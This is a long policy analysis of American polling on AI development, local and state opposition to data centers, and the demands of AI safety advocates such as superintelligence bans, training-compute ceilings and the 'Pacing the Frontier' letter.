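The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026, about the speed of AI development. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast, about a quarter said the pace was right, and 8% said it was too slow (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said it was too fast.

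In 2023 the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research group, found that 49% thought AI development was moving too fast, 15 points below the AP-NORC figure. Much of the apparent rise may come from the answers each poll offered. The institute recorded 19% as uncertain, while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of its three answers. Leaving out the uncertain group raises the 2023 figure to 60%.

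In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half gave that importance to technological innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

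People can want human control of AI for many reasons, and more of them worry about hacking and job losses than about extinction. In the October Ipsos poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs. A third saw a high risk of human extinction, including 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans. That is a large share for such a grave outcome, but a campaign that relied on extinction risk alone would start with a minority in both parties.

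Demand for AI regulation in general is broader. Two-thirds of Ipsos's respondents thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, including 80% of Democrats, 66% of independents and 54% of Republicans. However, someone who wants more regulation could be satisfied by the Hawley-Blumenthal testing programme, which would not forbid any training runs.

CNBC's October poll included a question closer to a limit. It gave 1,000 registered voters a choice between pausing the development of advanced AI until Congress adopts safety rules and continuing so as not to fall behind China. Overall, 52% chose the pause and 32% chose to continue. Among supporters of President Trump's MAGA movement, nearly 55% chose to continue and 27% chose the pause.

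The pause that CNBC's respondents chose is looser than the one in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The question, as UA.News describes it, did not include a compute threshold, prison sentences or a freeze on changes to models already in use, and it left the restart to Congress rather than to a new federal department. Some of the 52% might oppose these details, and others might want something stricter.

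Pollsters have asked about superintelligence since at least September 2023, when YouGov surveyed 1,118 voters for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation. According to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*, 63% agreed that regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence, 16% disagreed and 21% didn't know. The article also describes the question as being about "delaying" superintelligence, a much weaker aim. A voter could support a growth cap to delay superintelligence and still reject a permanent ban.

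The poll question closest to a compute limit comes from the Sentience Institute's nationally representative 2023 survey, which found 64% support for a global ban on data centers large enough to train AI smarter than humans. The survey also found 69% support for a six-month pause on AI development and 63% for a ban on developing smarter-than-human AI.

These numbers were encouraging for safety advocates, but the rest of the survey makes them hard to interpret. The institute deliberately left its terms undefined, and 34% of respondents believed that artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human abilities, already existed, while 24% believed superintelligence did. Respondents who held either belief and backed the data center ban may have been thinking of facilities already in use. Respondents also supported bans on sentient AI (70%), AI-enhanced humans (71%) and robot-human hybrids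 (72%). Support for every ban on strange technology fell between 63% and 72%, so part of the support for the data center ban probably came from a general willingness to forbid anything that sounded alarming.

### How much the wording matters

In its survey, the Sentience Institute also asked separately about support for and opposition to government regulation that slows AI development. In the first version, 71% supported it, so at most 29% could oppose it, but in the second version 37% did. At least eight points of opposition therefore come from the direction of the question, or from chance if different people answered each version. The usual cause is acquiescence, the tendency of some respondents to agree with whatever statement they hear. Even in the second version, opponents were well short of a majority.

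The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on June 10 and 11, 2026, about allowing a data center in their community. With no AI-specific rules, 57% said to keep it out and 21% would allow it. With safety guardrails attached, 38% would keep it out and 47% would allow it (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, 2026). The institute concluded that opposition depends less on the data centers than on whether they come with rules.

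That may be right, but the experiment can't establish it. To show that AI rules in particular reassure people, the institute would have to offer some voters a different reassurance, such as a promise of lower bills, and compare the results. ARI's poll included something like this different reassurance. Only 24% of its respondents would still stop a data center that had to disclose its electricity use, pay for its own grid works and go through public review. Different firms asked the two questions, so the gap between 38% and 24% is only suggestive, but it doesn't support the idea that neighbours care more about AI safety than about electricity.

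The institute's figures by party are also easy to misread. It says that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would accept a local data center with guardrails, but those figures can't come from a question on which only 47% of all voters would allow one. They fit another question in the same poll, in which voters chose between a data center with guardrails and one without any rules, and 74% chose guardrails. A voter who wanted neither could still have chosen guardrails as the less bad option. When simply offered a data center without rules, 63% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans would have kept it out.

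A randomised experiment gives better evidence than a comparison of two polls. Researchers randomly assign each respondent one version of a question, so any difference in the answers beyond chance must come from the version. The University of Virginia's National Security Institute ran such an experiment comparing data centers with distribution warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. Its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people judge the other three facilities by their pros and cons, but that their opinions of data centers are opinions of the AI industry. The institute regards data centers as vital to national security, so it had no motive to exaggerate the depth of opposition.

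Harvard researchers found middling support for data centers when they asked people about four kinds of local project. On a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), data centers scored 0.51, behind car factories (0.57) and online-shopping warehouses (0.61) but ahead of petrochemical plants (0.37), according to the Salata Institute. Gallup found far more opposition, with 71% against a nearby AI data center and 53% against a nearby nuclear plant. Naming AI in the question may have contributed to the difference, though opinion was also changing quickly.

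For a compute limit, the most valuable polling experiment would vary whether the question mentions China. According to UA.News, CNBC's question gave respondents a reason for each answer, with safety rules for one and China for the other. If the pollsters had asked a random half of the sample the same question without China, the difference would show how much support that argument adds. With only one version, the poll cannot show whether MAGA voters prefer to continue because of China, because they trust the president, or because they like AI.

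Fewer than half of adults in AP-NORC's polling rate competition with China as highly important, which suggests that arguments based on it have limited reach. In Annenberg's polling, the share of Americans who expect AI to hurt the country's competition with China is 38 percentage points larger than the share who expect it to help.

Majorities in both parties worry about AI's effect on employment, but pollsters can't separate concern about AI from concern about work with a question that mentions only lost jobs. A fair test would tell some respondents about the jobs that AI could eliminate, others about the construction jobs that a halt would eliminate, and a third group about neither.

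### Would the same people support a compute cap?

Most Americans want to halt data centers. This does not establish that most want to limit AI, but there is some evidence that the two views are connected. The Virginia experiment supports a connection, as does Milltown's finding that few opponents of data centers know of one near their home. Young adults are also the most hostile to both data centers and AI. In the Ipsos poll, 80% of people under 30 opposed a data center in their community, and 65% thought AI was bad for society, the highest share of any age group.

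Opposition to data centers jumped in Annenberg's surveys while opinion of AI stayed the same, and heavy users of AI objected to data centers almost as much as people who never use it. Prophecy Gov, an AI startup, collected 10,202 comments on data centers from meetings of 417 local governments in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *America hates data centers* (2026) reports that 90.5% of them were negative but only 21% mentioned AI. Water came up most often. People who speak at such meetings are not a sample of the public, and they have good reason to focus on local issues, because a planning board can act on water use but can hardly refuse a permit over superintelligence. Even so, most of the comments opposed data centers without mentioning AI, the issue that matters most for a training limit.

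Separate majorities for a construction halt and a pause on advanced AI don't show that a majority supports both. In Heatmap's poll, at least 55% of every party group, and therefore at least 55% of all voters, supported a construction halt. In CNBC's, 52% supported a pause on advanced AI. If support is 55% for one and 52% for the other, the share supporting both could be anywhere from 7% to 52%. Finding the actual share would require a poll that asks the same people both questions and reports how their answers overlap.

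The party figures suggest that the construction halt and the AI pause may draw different supporters. A majority of Republicans backed the halt, while most MAGA voters, who make up about 60% of Republicans according to the Ipsos poll, rejected the pause. The comparison is imperfect because, judging by the published accounts, only the question about the pause mentioned China. But it suggests that a sponsor who replaced the construction halt with a training limit could lose Republican voters.

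Many supporters of a halt also seem to want better terms for data centers rather than fewer of them. In ARI's poll, 58% would let a project go ahead if it disclosed its electricity use, paid for its own grid work and went through public review. A cap on training compute would give these voters none of those things. Their support for a halt helps safety advocates only while developers refuse to meet their conditions, and a company that paid for its power lines might win many of them over.

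A majority may still support a compute limit. The poll in which 52% favored pausing advanced AI is better evidence of this than any data center poll, because the question was about AI development. But respondents did not have to say how high the limit should be, and few voters are likely to have a view on that.

### Salience and the effect of a campaign

Salience is how much an issue weighs when people vote. Poll questions about data centers don't measure it well, because they prompt respondents to think about an issue they may rarely consider, and respondents give up nothing by answering. Pew came closer to measuring salience in the fall of 2026 by asking about politicians. It found that 58% of adults disliked political leaders who support building data centers locally, 41% of them "a lot", and only 9% liked such leaders. The dislike was more common among Democrats (69%) than Republicans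 (49%).

Poll answers don't necessarily predict votes. Someone can dislike a senator's position on data centers and still re-elect them because of taxes or immigration, so election results and the November exit poll are better evidence of how the issue affects votes. AI is also a hard issue to vote on because neither party has a clear advantage. In the Ipsos poll, 49% of respondents trusted neither party to handle it, as did 39% in the AP-NORC poll.

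Opinions about data centers may change quickly because people formed them quickly. A quarter of adults told Pew in January that they had heard nothing about data centers, and in June CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reported that few respondents said they knew a lot about them. So far, people who have heard more have been more hostile. In Pew's August survey, 73% of those who had heard a lot about data centers were uncomfortable with one nearby, against 66% of those who had heard a little. But those who had heard a lot were also more likely to be very comfortable (11% against 6%), so publicity may be strengthening opinions on both sides. It's also possible that people who already dislike data centers pay more attention to news about them.

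The industry has begun trying to change public opinion. Heatmap reported in June that the Data Center Coalition, the main trade group, had set up a nonprofit called America Connects to run advertising in at least eight states. One of its videos, aimed at Texans, had more than 12 million views on YouTube. Opposition kept rising in Annenberg's and Pew's surveys that summer, although it might have risen faster without the advertising.

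A training limit would face a different campaign, probably about China and economic growth, and voters have heard that argument much less than the one about electricity bills. CNBC's respondents heard it only in one clause of a question, and they still preferred a pause by 20 points. Months of television advertising against a particular bill, with a named threshold and prison sentences to attack, would be a much harder test of that support.

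## Disputes over data centers: residents, environmental groups and state pauses

Local disputes are better evidence than polls of how much people care, because people who fight a data center give up evenings and sometimes hire lawyers. Opponents stopped far more projects in 2026 than in any earlier year. It is harder to tell whether this has reduced the compute available for frontier AI, because developers drop projects for many reasons and often propose new ones elsewhere.

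### How many projects residents have stopped

The two most cited counts of data center projects affected by local opposition come from Heatmap and Data Center Watch. Heatmap surveys public officials, regulatory filings and local media, and counts projects that developers cancelled after sustained local opposition. Data Center Watch, which the political risk analyst Miquel Vila maintains at the firm 10a Labs, also counts projects that opponents have delayed.

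Heatmap counted two cancelled data center projects in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, 21 of them in the second half of that year, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*. The 25 projects would have drawn at least 4.7 gigawatts. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that could run about 3.4 million H100s, twice as many as Epoch AI thinks OpenAI was using in December 2025. The pace rose sharply in 2026. Projects cancelled between January and September were worth at least $260 billion, half of it in the third quarter, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). The total is probably higher, since only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment.

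Data Center Watch counted at least 48 blocked or stalled projects in 2025, Fortune (2026) reported in May. Its *Q1 2026* then found at least 75 in three months and described this as a structural shift rather than a cyclical spike. But the next quarter brought only 45, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Part of the first-quarter surge may have been seasonal, because Data Center Watch attributes some of it to uncertainty created by state legislatures, most of which finish their sessions by early summer.

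The climate company Relae, formerly Carbon Direct, runs a third tracker. It found that community opposition stopped 16 projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*).

| Tracker | Reported by | Period | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Gizmodo, Understanding AI | 2025 | 25 cancelled | Over $50 billion |
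| Heatmap | Heatmap | January–September 2026 | – | At least $260 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Fortune | 2025 | 48 blocked or delayed | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | 75 blocked or delayed | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | TechSpot | April–June 2026 | 45 blocked or delayed | $68 billion |
| Relae | Johnson | July–September 2026 | 16 stopped | – |

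The dollar totals are much less reliable than the trend. In *Data center cancellations double*, McLaren (2026) reports that $64 billion of planned investment was halted in the third quarter, about half of Heatmap's figure for the same months. Johnson reports $271 million for everything withdrawn or stalled since 2024, almost certainly an error for $271 billion, since a single large data center costs more than $1 billion.

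Heatmap found that about 40% of the projects that faced sustained opposition in its 2025 review ended in cancellation, and it puts the share for 2026 at about half. To estimate how many of these projects would have gone ahead without opposition, Heatmap would need the cancellation rate for similar projects that nobody fought. Peter Freed, formerly Meta's director of energy strategy, expects developers to complete only about 10% of the projects now under way, according to Gizmodo. If he is even roughly right, most contested projects would have failed anyway, and residents may sometimes be taking credit for a developer's change of plan.

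Local opposition is only one of several things slowing construction. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites an estimate by Sightline Climate, a data firm, that up to half of the world's projects due in 2026 could run late, and lists power constraints and shortages of grid equipment as causes alongside local resistance. Industrial Info, which tracks industrial projects, counted 186 American data centers cancelled or on hold among those due to start between 2025 and 2027, far more than either opposition tracker found in 2025.

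Builders spent $81.5 billion on American data centers in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and broke ground on 116 projects, according to *Data Center Report*, an analysis by Guckes and Bell for the construction data firm ConstructConnect. Residents have therefore at most slowed the industry's growth.

### How Howell Township stopped one

Howell Township, Michigan, shows how a small community can win. A developer needed a zoning exemption to build a billion-dollar data center there, reportedly for Meta. When the planning commission took up the request on September 23, 2025, so many people came that the meeting moved to a larger room. "Normally we have like three people at our meetings," vice chair Robert Spaulding told them, according to Understanding AI. More than a hundred people spoke against the project, and the meeting went on past 2 a.m.

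In November the township adopted a six-month moratorium on data center development. Officials could still have approved the project after it ended, but the delay hurt the developer, which was in a hurry and later withdrew the proposal.

Opponents of the data center in Howell could work together without agreeing on what should happen to AI, because the dispute was about one piece of land. Dan Bonello, one of the organisers, described a crowd that ranged from goths to grandmothers with walkers and insisted that the fight was not political. This local focus also limits what they can do for a compute cap, because once the developer had gone, they had no local decision left to influence.

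Local opposition doesn't always stop a data center, even in the same state. Fortune reported that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center, but construction began weeks later. The project would cost sixteen times as much as Howell's, so the number of cancelled projects can be a misleading measure of how much compute residents have blocked.

### What residents object to

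Water use was the most common objection to data centers in Heatmap's review of 2025, raised in more than 40% of contested projects. A newsletter by Energy Central, a site for the power industry, lists Heatmap's next most common objections as power demand, higher bills, noise and the effect on rural land, in that order.

Understanding AI considers fears about data centers' water use greatly exaggerated, because the centers use little compared with factories, farms or leisure. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, while public water systems withdraw roughly 39 billion gallons a day. But in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Residents may therefore be right to worry about a large site on a small water system, depending on its cooling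 system and the local supply, even though the national alarm is overblown.

Developers can reduce water use, the most common objection to data centers, with closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same water. But systems that avoid evaporation generally need more electricity, which can worsen objections to power demand.

The evidence on electricity is stronger, though people often overstate it. Gizmodo, citing Bloomberg, writes that bills near data centers rose 267% in five years. But Bloomberg analyzed wholesale prices, which make up only part of a household bill, and 267% was the extreme case. Fortune (2026) reported in June on studies projecting that data centers will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6% to 29% by the end of the decade. A typical household's bill would rise by less, but a family would still notice the increase at the upper end of that range.

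Noise and land matter most in rural areas. In May 2026, hundreds of people protested against a planned 40,000-acre data center in Utah backed by the investor Kevin O'Leary. At full size it would use about nine gigawatts, more than twice what the whole state uses now. O'Leary called the online backlash "AI-generated", according to Energy Central.

Secrecy hardly appears in Heatmap's list, but it was prominent in *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026), which analysed 798 Reddit posts about data centers and more than 100,000 comments. The paper used a language model to sort the posts by stance, then grouped the opponents' arguments by topic. Resource consumption made up 42.8%, disputes over siting and secrecy 34.2%, general political opposition 13%, and complaints about political and corporate accountability 8%.

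The 42.8% partly reflects the method. The researchers told the model to label any post that raised concerns about water, electricity, cost or health as opposed, so people who worried about water but were undecided about the project also counted as opponents. They applied no such rule to secrecy, which makes its share more striking. The Dalles, for example, sued to keep Google's water use out of a newspaper before releasing the figures. Reddit users are not a sample of residents, but the finding on secrecy fits Howell, where people were arguing about a data center whose likely owner they knew only from reports.

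Few of these objections are about AI itself. Similarly, only about a fifth of the comments from local government meetings in 2026 mentioned AI.

### State pauses

By September 2026, two states, New York and Texas, had blocked new data centers statewide, according to Heatmap's *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026). New York acted first, when Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, ordered a one-year pause. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez had wanted three years and has been touring the state to persuade Hochul to sign her Responsible Data Center Development Act, which would extend the pause. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* treats their negotiation as an early test of whether centrist and progressive Democrats can agree on data centers.

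Texas stopped approving grid connections for new data centers. This is the more surprising of the two pauses, because Texas leans Republican and Heatmap's review of 2025 found no projects there canceled because of local opposition. A state can evidently pause data centers without a wave of local cancellations like Howell's, if officials start to worry about the grid.

Both pauses are narrower than the national halt that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez propose. A halt to new permits doesn't stop a data center already running or prevent its owner from replacing old chips with faster ones. The federal bill would also ban upgrades. Texas's approach probably leaves another gap, since a developer that generates all its own power may not need a grid connection. Neither pause limits what anyone may train on chips already in the state.

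In September, Heatmap counted at least 15 states with moratorium bills and thought that few if any of the bills could become law in the short term. Maine's legislature had already passed one, but Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it. Heatmap considered New Hampshire the most likely state to adopt a moratorium, and Governor Kelly Ayotte, a Republican, plans to include one in her next budget proposal. A pause there would affect the industry very little, because New Hampshire has almost no data centers and Heatmap had recorded only two disputes there, both of which ended in cancellation. Heatmap ranked Arizona second. Its attorney general, Kris Mayes, a Democrat, called for a pause because of the strain on the grid and cuts to the state's water supply. An Arizona pause would matter much more, since developers want to build around Phoenix.

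These officials belong to both parties, so a state pause need not be partisan, but it can quickly become so. Hochul and President Trump had briefly sounded alike on protecting households from higher bills. Axios reported that after her order, a White House official accused Democrats of trying to "stifle innovation" and weaken America against China. A senator considering a vote for a national halt can expect the same accusation.

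### What environmental groups want

Food & Water Watch, an environmental advocacy group, has gone furthest among the large national campaigns. On November 17, 2026, it hosted a press conference outside the Capitol at which House Democrats urged Congress to pass the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill. According to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026), the speakers included Representatives Jim McGovern of Massachusetts and Chellie Pingree of Maine and Members-elect Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan.

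McGovern is the most useful of these allies. He is the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, which sets the terms on which most bills reach the floor, and he would normally become its chair when Democrats take over in January. Pingree is in line to chair the subcommittee that funds the Interior Department. A halt would also need 60 votes in the Senate, where neither has much influence.

The group's reasons are mostly environmental and economic. Pingree cited energy prices, the grid, and dirty air and water. Mitch Jones, a policy director at Food & Water Watch, said in a statement that the cancelled projects showed "vast and growing grassroots opposition", according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). The group wants a halt, as do more than 250 environmental organisations that asked Congress for one in December 2025.

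Other environmental groups have focused more on the conditions for building data centers. In 2025 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) urged PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, to make new data centers bring their own power supply or accept cuts when electricity runs short. The Sierra Club has fought utilities' plans to build gas plants for data centers and has pressed large customers to demand clean power. Developers who accepted these conditions could keep building, so such groups could support a halt as a bargaining position and withdraw their support once they had a good deal.

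The AI Now Institute, a research group that criticises the power of technology companies, explicitly connects data centers to AI, which most residents don't. In the institute's guide to data center policy, *AI Regulation* argues that rules for data centers and rules for AI belong together, so that nobody builds a data center to run harmful technology. The rules it proposes focus on uses of AI and don't include a ceiling on compute. They would ban AI for emotion detection, social scoring, military applications and oil extraction, among other things, and require independent oversight from data collection through deployment. The institute also wants data center permits to stay firmly under state and local control, which makes it a natural partner against preemption but a less obvious one for supporters of a federal regulator that decides who may train which models.

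### Moving the project or paying for the power

A cancelled project reduces the world's compute only if nobody builds the same capacity elsewhere. Heatmap's and Data Center Watch's totals seem to count a project in full even if its developer files a similar plan elsewhere, as the developer in Matthews, North Carolina, did. Cancellation can even help a competitor, because transformers and other power equipment are in short supply and the competitor can buy what the cancelled project would have used.

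Moving abroad takes longer and may run into export controls, but OpenAI's project in the United Arab Emirates shows that companies will do it. Local opponents have also mostly ignored the rest of the supply chain. Understanding AI, citing *Wired*, notes that factories making servers and electrical gear for data centers face almost no opposition. Blocking a data center in one township will therefore not stop the chips from being made.

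Local opposition still has some effect, because a developer that has to start again loses months. If many states stopped issuing permits at the same time, companies would run out of convenient sites, so the Texas pause matters more for compute than any township's, particularly if it lasts.

A company can also keep its planned site and address the complaints behind the opposition. In January 2026 Trump announced that he was working with technology companies to keep data centers from raising household bills, and within a day Microsoft published a five-point plan to limit its data centers' effect on communities. Minnesota had already passed laws to limit the energy and water that data centers use.

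Making companies pay for their power would hardly limit compute. An H100 drawing 1.4 kilowatts uses about 12,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs about $1,000 at eight cents per kilowatt-hour. The chip has sold for $25,000 or more. Even if ratepayer protection doubled the power bill, a developer would probably still buy the chip.

It is less clear that such a deal would satisfy residents. In January, Hochul was expected to propose charging data centers more for electricity, but by September she had ordered a pause anyway. On-site generation takes the load off the grid but puts a power plant near residents, giving them a new reason to object. In Lee County, North Carolina, nearly 200 residents came to a commissioners' meeting to demand a moratorium on a site that would have run on gas from fracking, according to The New Republic's *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers*. The site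 was for mining cryptocurrency, and it made little difference to people living nearby whether the computers were training an AI model.

Ratepayer protection is a good substitute for a compute cap in Congress, where senators want something to vote for, but not in places like Lee County. Safety advocates should worry more about the senators, because only Congress can set a national limit.

### A national campaign for local fights

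Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez hope to turn these disputes into a national movement. The New Republic's article, which supports a moratorium, argues that they have framed their own proposal badly. Their bill emphasizes wealth redistribution, job losses and climate, while the people who win local fights talk about water, land, electricity and control. The article says those people share a belief that whoever bears the consequences should make the decision. It mentions the Missouri Farm Bureau, a Republican legislator who led a bipartisan moratorium effort in Michigan, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who proposed letting communities limit construction. Such allies could leave if they stopped seeing the cause as their own.

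The locations of the disputes support this warning. Most of the cancellations in 2025 were in Republican states such as Kentucky and Indiana, in counties that voted for Trump in 2024. Conservatives have already had trouble sharing the cause with opponents of Trump. Axios reported that critics accused Humans First, a group with Tea Party ties, of being a front for the left after people with anti-Trump signs turned up at data center protests it had organised.

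*Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight*, in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, argues for a national moratorium. It describes the crowds at Howell and elsewhere as the diverse, nonpartisan working-class coalition that the left has long wanted, and a moratorium as the only leverage that could force democratic control of AI. On this view, the halt matters because people can make demands in exchange for lifting it. That is a fair answer to one weakness of local victories, which leave companies free to build elsewhere and give the winners no say over AI itself. The federal bill takes the same approach by listing conditions for ending the halt.

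It doesn't answer the objection about Republicans, and *Jacobin*'s enthusiasm for a coalition the left has dreamed of is the kind of branding that *The New Republic* warns against. The two articles also call for different policies. A county veto would satisfy a farmer who wants his county to decide, but other counties could still approve data centers. A national halt would stop construction everywhere, including in places that want the tax revenue. Only the national halt would restrain compute, but a county veto would do more to keep rural conservatives in the coalition.

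## What AI safety advocates ask for

A limit on training compute would do little for people fighting a data center, but it would directly address what safety advocates fear. Yet few of the advocates' letters, platforms and endorsements ask for such a limit. The texts with the most signatures call for a ban on superintelligence, or for the means to slow AI development later. The proposed limits in FLOP come from a few specialist organisations.

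### A ban on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, organised an open letter in March 2023 that asked AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but the labs continued. On October 22, 2025, the institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until there was strong public support for building superintelligence and broad scientific consensus that developers could do so safely and controllably.

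Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) reported that hundreds of public figures from across the ideological spectrum had signed the petition. The Future of Life Institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, also signed, as did Walter Kim, head of the National Association of Evangelicals. The number of signatures has since reached about 134,000, judging by a list of open letters on the institute's website.

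The statement does not mention compute. Enforcing it would probably require a compute threshold, but a signatory could accept the principle and reject any particular threshold. Signatories disagree about whether the statement calls for a ban. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that experts want to ban superintelligence, while Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the statement "is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Russell reads it as asking only for adequate safety measures before superintelligence is developed.

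The institute also oversold the poll it released with the statement. Tegmark said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, apparently because only 5% supported the current unregulated development. But the other 95% would include anyone who wanted modest rules or had no opinion. When asked directly, 64% of respondents opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, close to what YouGov found in 2023.

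*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, repeats the call to prohibit superintelligence and adds more than 30 other principles. These include off-switches for powerful systems, independent review before companies develop highly autonomous ones, and criminal penalties for executives whose products cause catastrophic harm. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), the declaration grew out of a private meeting in a New Orleans hotel that January. The roughly 90 attendees included church leaders, union representatives, Sanders supporters and MAGA commentators, and they found out who else was coming only when they arrived.

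The organisations behind the declaration range from the Congress of Christian Leaders to the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the consumer group Public Citizen. The declaration has no compute threshold and doesn't mention data centers, electricity or water, even though that subject has brought the most people to public meetings. The omission may have made the declaration easier to sign, since supporters could disagree about whether to stop data center construction.

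### Ceilings on training

Two of the safety organisations have backed specific ceilings. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s, wrote the agreement that would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, helped write *A Narrow Path*, which would set the ceiling at 10²⁷ FLOP. The two groups agree about the danger as closely as any in the movement, but *A Narrow Path* would allow training runs a thousand times larger.

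ControlAI also endorsed the Pro-Human declaration, as did Malo Bourgon of MIRI, so people who want a hard ceiling will sign a text without one. It is therefore hard to tell from a signature how strict a law the signatory would accept, because the declaration goes as far as some supporters want and is a compromise for others.

Both ceilings come from proposals for international agreements, and a treaty is harder to get through the Senate than an ordinary bill. MIRI's researchers would have inspectors track AI chips and check how their owners use them, because neither the United States nor China would trust the other's word. Some advocates could therefore favour a compute limit but hesitate over an American law that came before any deal with China. When Casar presented the superintelligence bill, he told reporters that people in the tech industry and elsewhere had resisted a mandatory domestic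 pause without an international agreement, according to Roll Call. His bill would direct the new AI department to work with the State Department on such agreements, but the domestic pause would start without them.

### A pause if rivals pause

In March 2026, Michaël Trazzi led the group Stop The AI Race on a march through San Francisco, stopping at the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The group's event page made a single demand, that every CEO of a leading AI company publicly commit to "pausing frontier AI development if every other lab does the same".

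Trazzi had put the idea to Google first. Understanding AI reports that in September 2025 he and another protester, Denys Sheremet, held a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office for two and a half weeks. Four months later, a journalist at Davos asked Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's CEO, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other companies joined, and he replied "I think so". Trazzi has argued that a CEO's vague expectation is different from a commitment.

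The narrow demand attracted people who dislike general protests against AI. The novelist Robin Sloan, who marched, wrote that he would not have joined a march against AI as such, but admired a demand that companies could conceivably meet. SFist (2026) pointed out that, in keeping the demand simple, the organisers did not say what they wanted anyone to accomplish during the pause.

Even if every CEO promised to stop frontier development once the others had stopped, none of them would have to stop first. Someone would still have to pick a date, decide which training runs count as frontier development and check that everyone complied, including developers in China. The companies might also break antitrust law if they agreed among themselves to hold back their products, a problem that OpenAI employee Geoff Penington has raised. A statute could solve most of these problems for American companies,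 so the demand for these promises is best seen as a way to get CEOs on record so that they find it harder to oppose such a statute later.

At a march through London on February 28, 2026, the British branch of the activist group PauseAI asked CEOs to publicly support a pause, which PauseAI (2026) called the first step towards binding international regulation. PauseAI gave no compute figure there.

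### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026, 1,134 AI company employees signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the American government to back international work on technical and political tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories fear that AI systems will soon do much of the research that improves AI, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results.

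The open letter from frontier lab employees doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. In his newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz considers this its great strength, because people who disagree about whether a slowdown is necessary can still agree to prepare for one. He also praises its choice of "pacing" over "pause". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

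Support was uneven across companies. An early count quoted by TheZvi, which uses LinkedIn figures for company size, puts the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Employees who didn't sign within a day may not have seen the letter. A launch-day copy of the list, posted online in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), shows that 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous, so nearly a quarter were unwilling to be seen backing a letter that their own chief executives could endorse.

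MIRI's Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thought the letter was soft. He objected to its opening promise of a "dramatically better future" and to the phrase "emerging risks," which could cover both today's misbehaving models and human extinction. He doubted that the security measures and oversight it mentions would help at all against a self-improving superintelligence. TheZvi agrees that the wording is ambiguous but thinks it had to be to attract so many senior people.

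The letter doesn't call for a compute limit, though the tools it proposes would make one easier to enforce. Inspectors who could verify how a foreign company uses its chips could also check that its training runs stay under a ceiling. But a ceiling on individual runs would miss much of what worries the signatories. Automated research consists largely of many small experiments and of AI agents writing code and reading results, so a company could do enormous amounts of it without any run exceeding the ceiling. Limiting that research would require something closer to the AI Futures Project's rules on how companies divide their compute. Employees who signed the letter have no obvious reason to prefer a FLOP ceiling to those rules.

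### Tests and oversight without a cap

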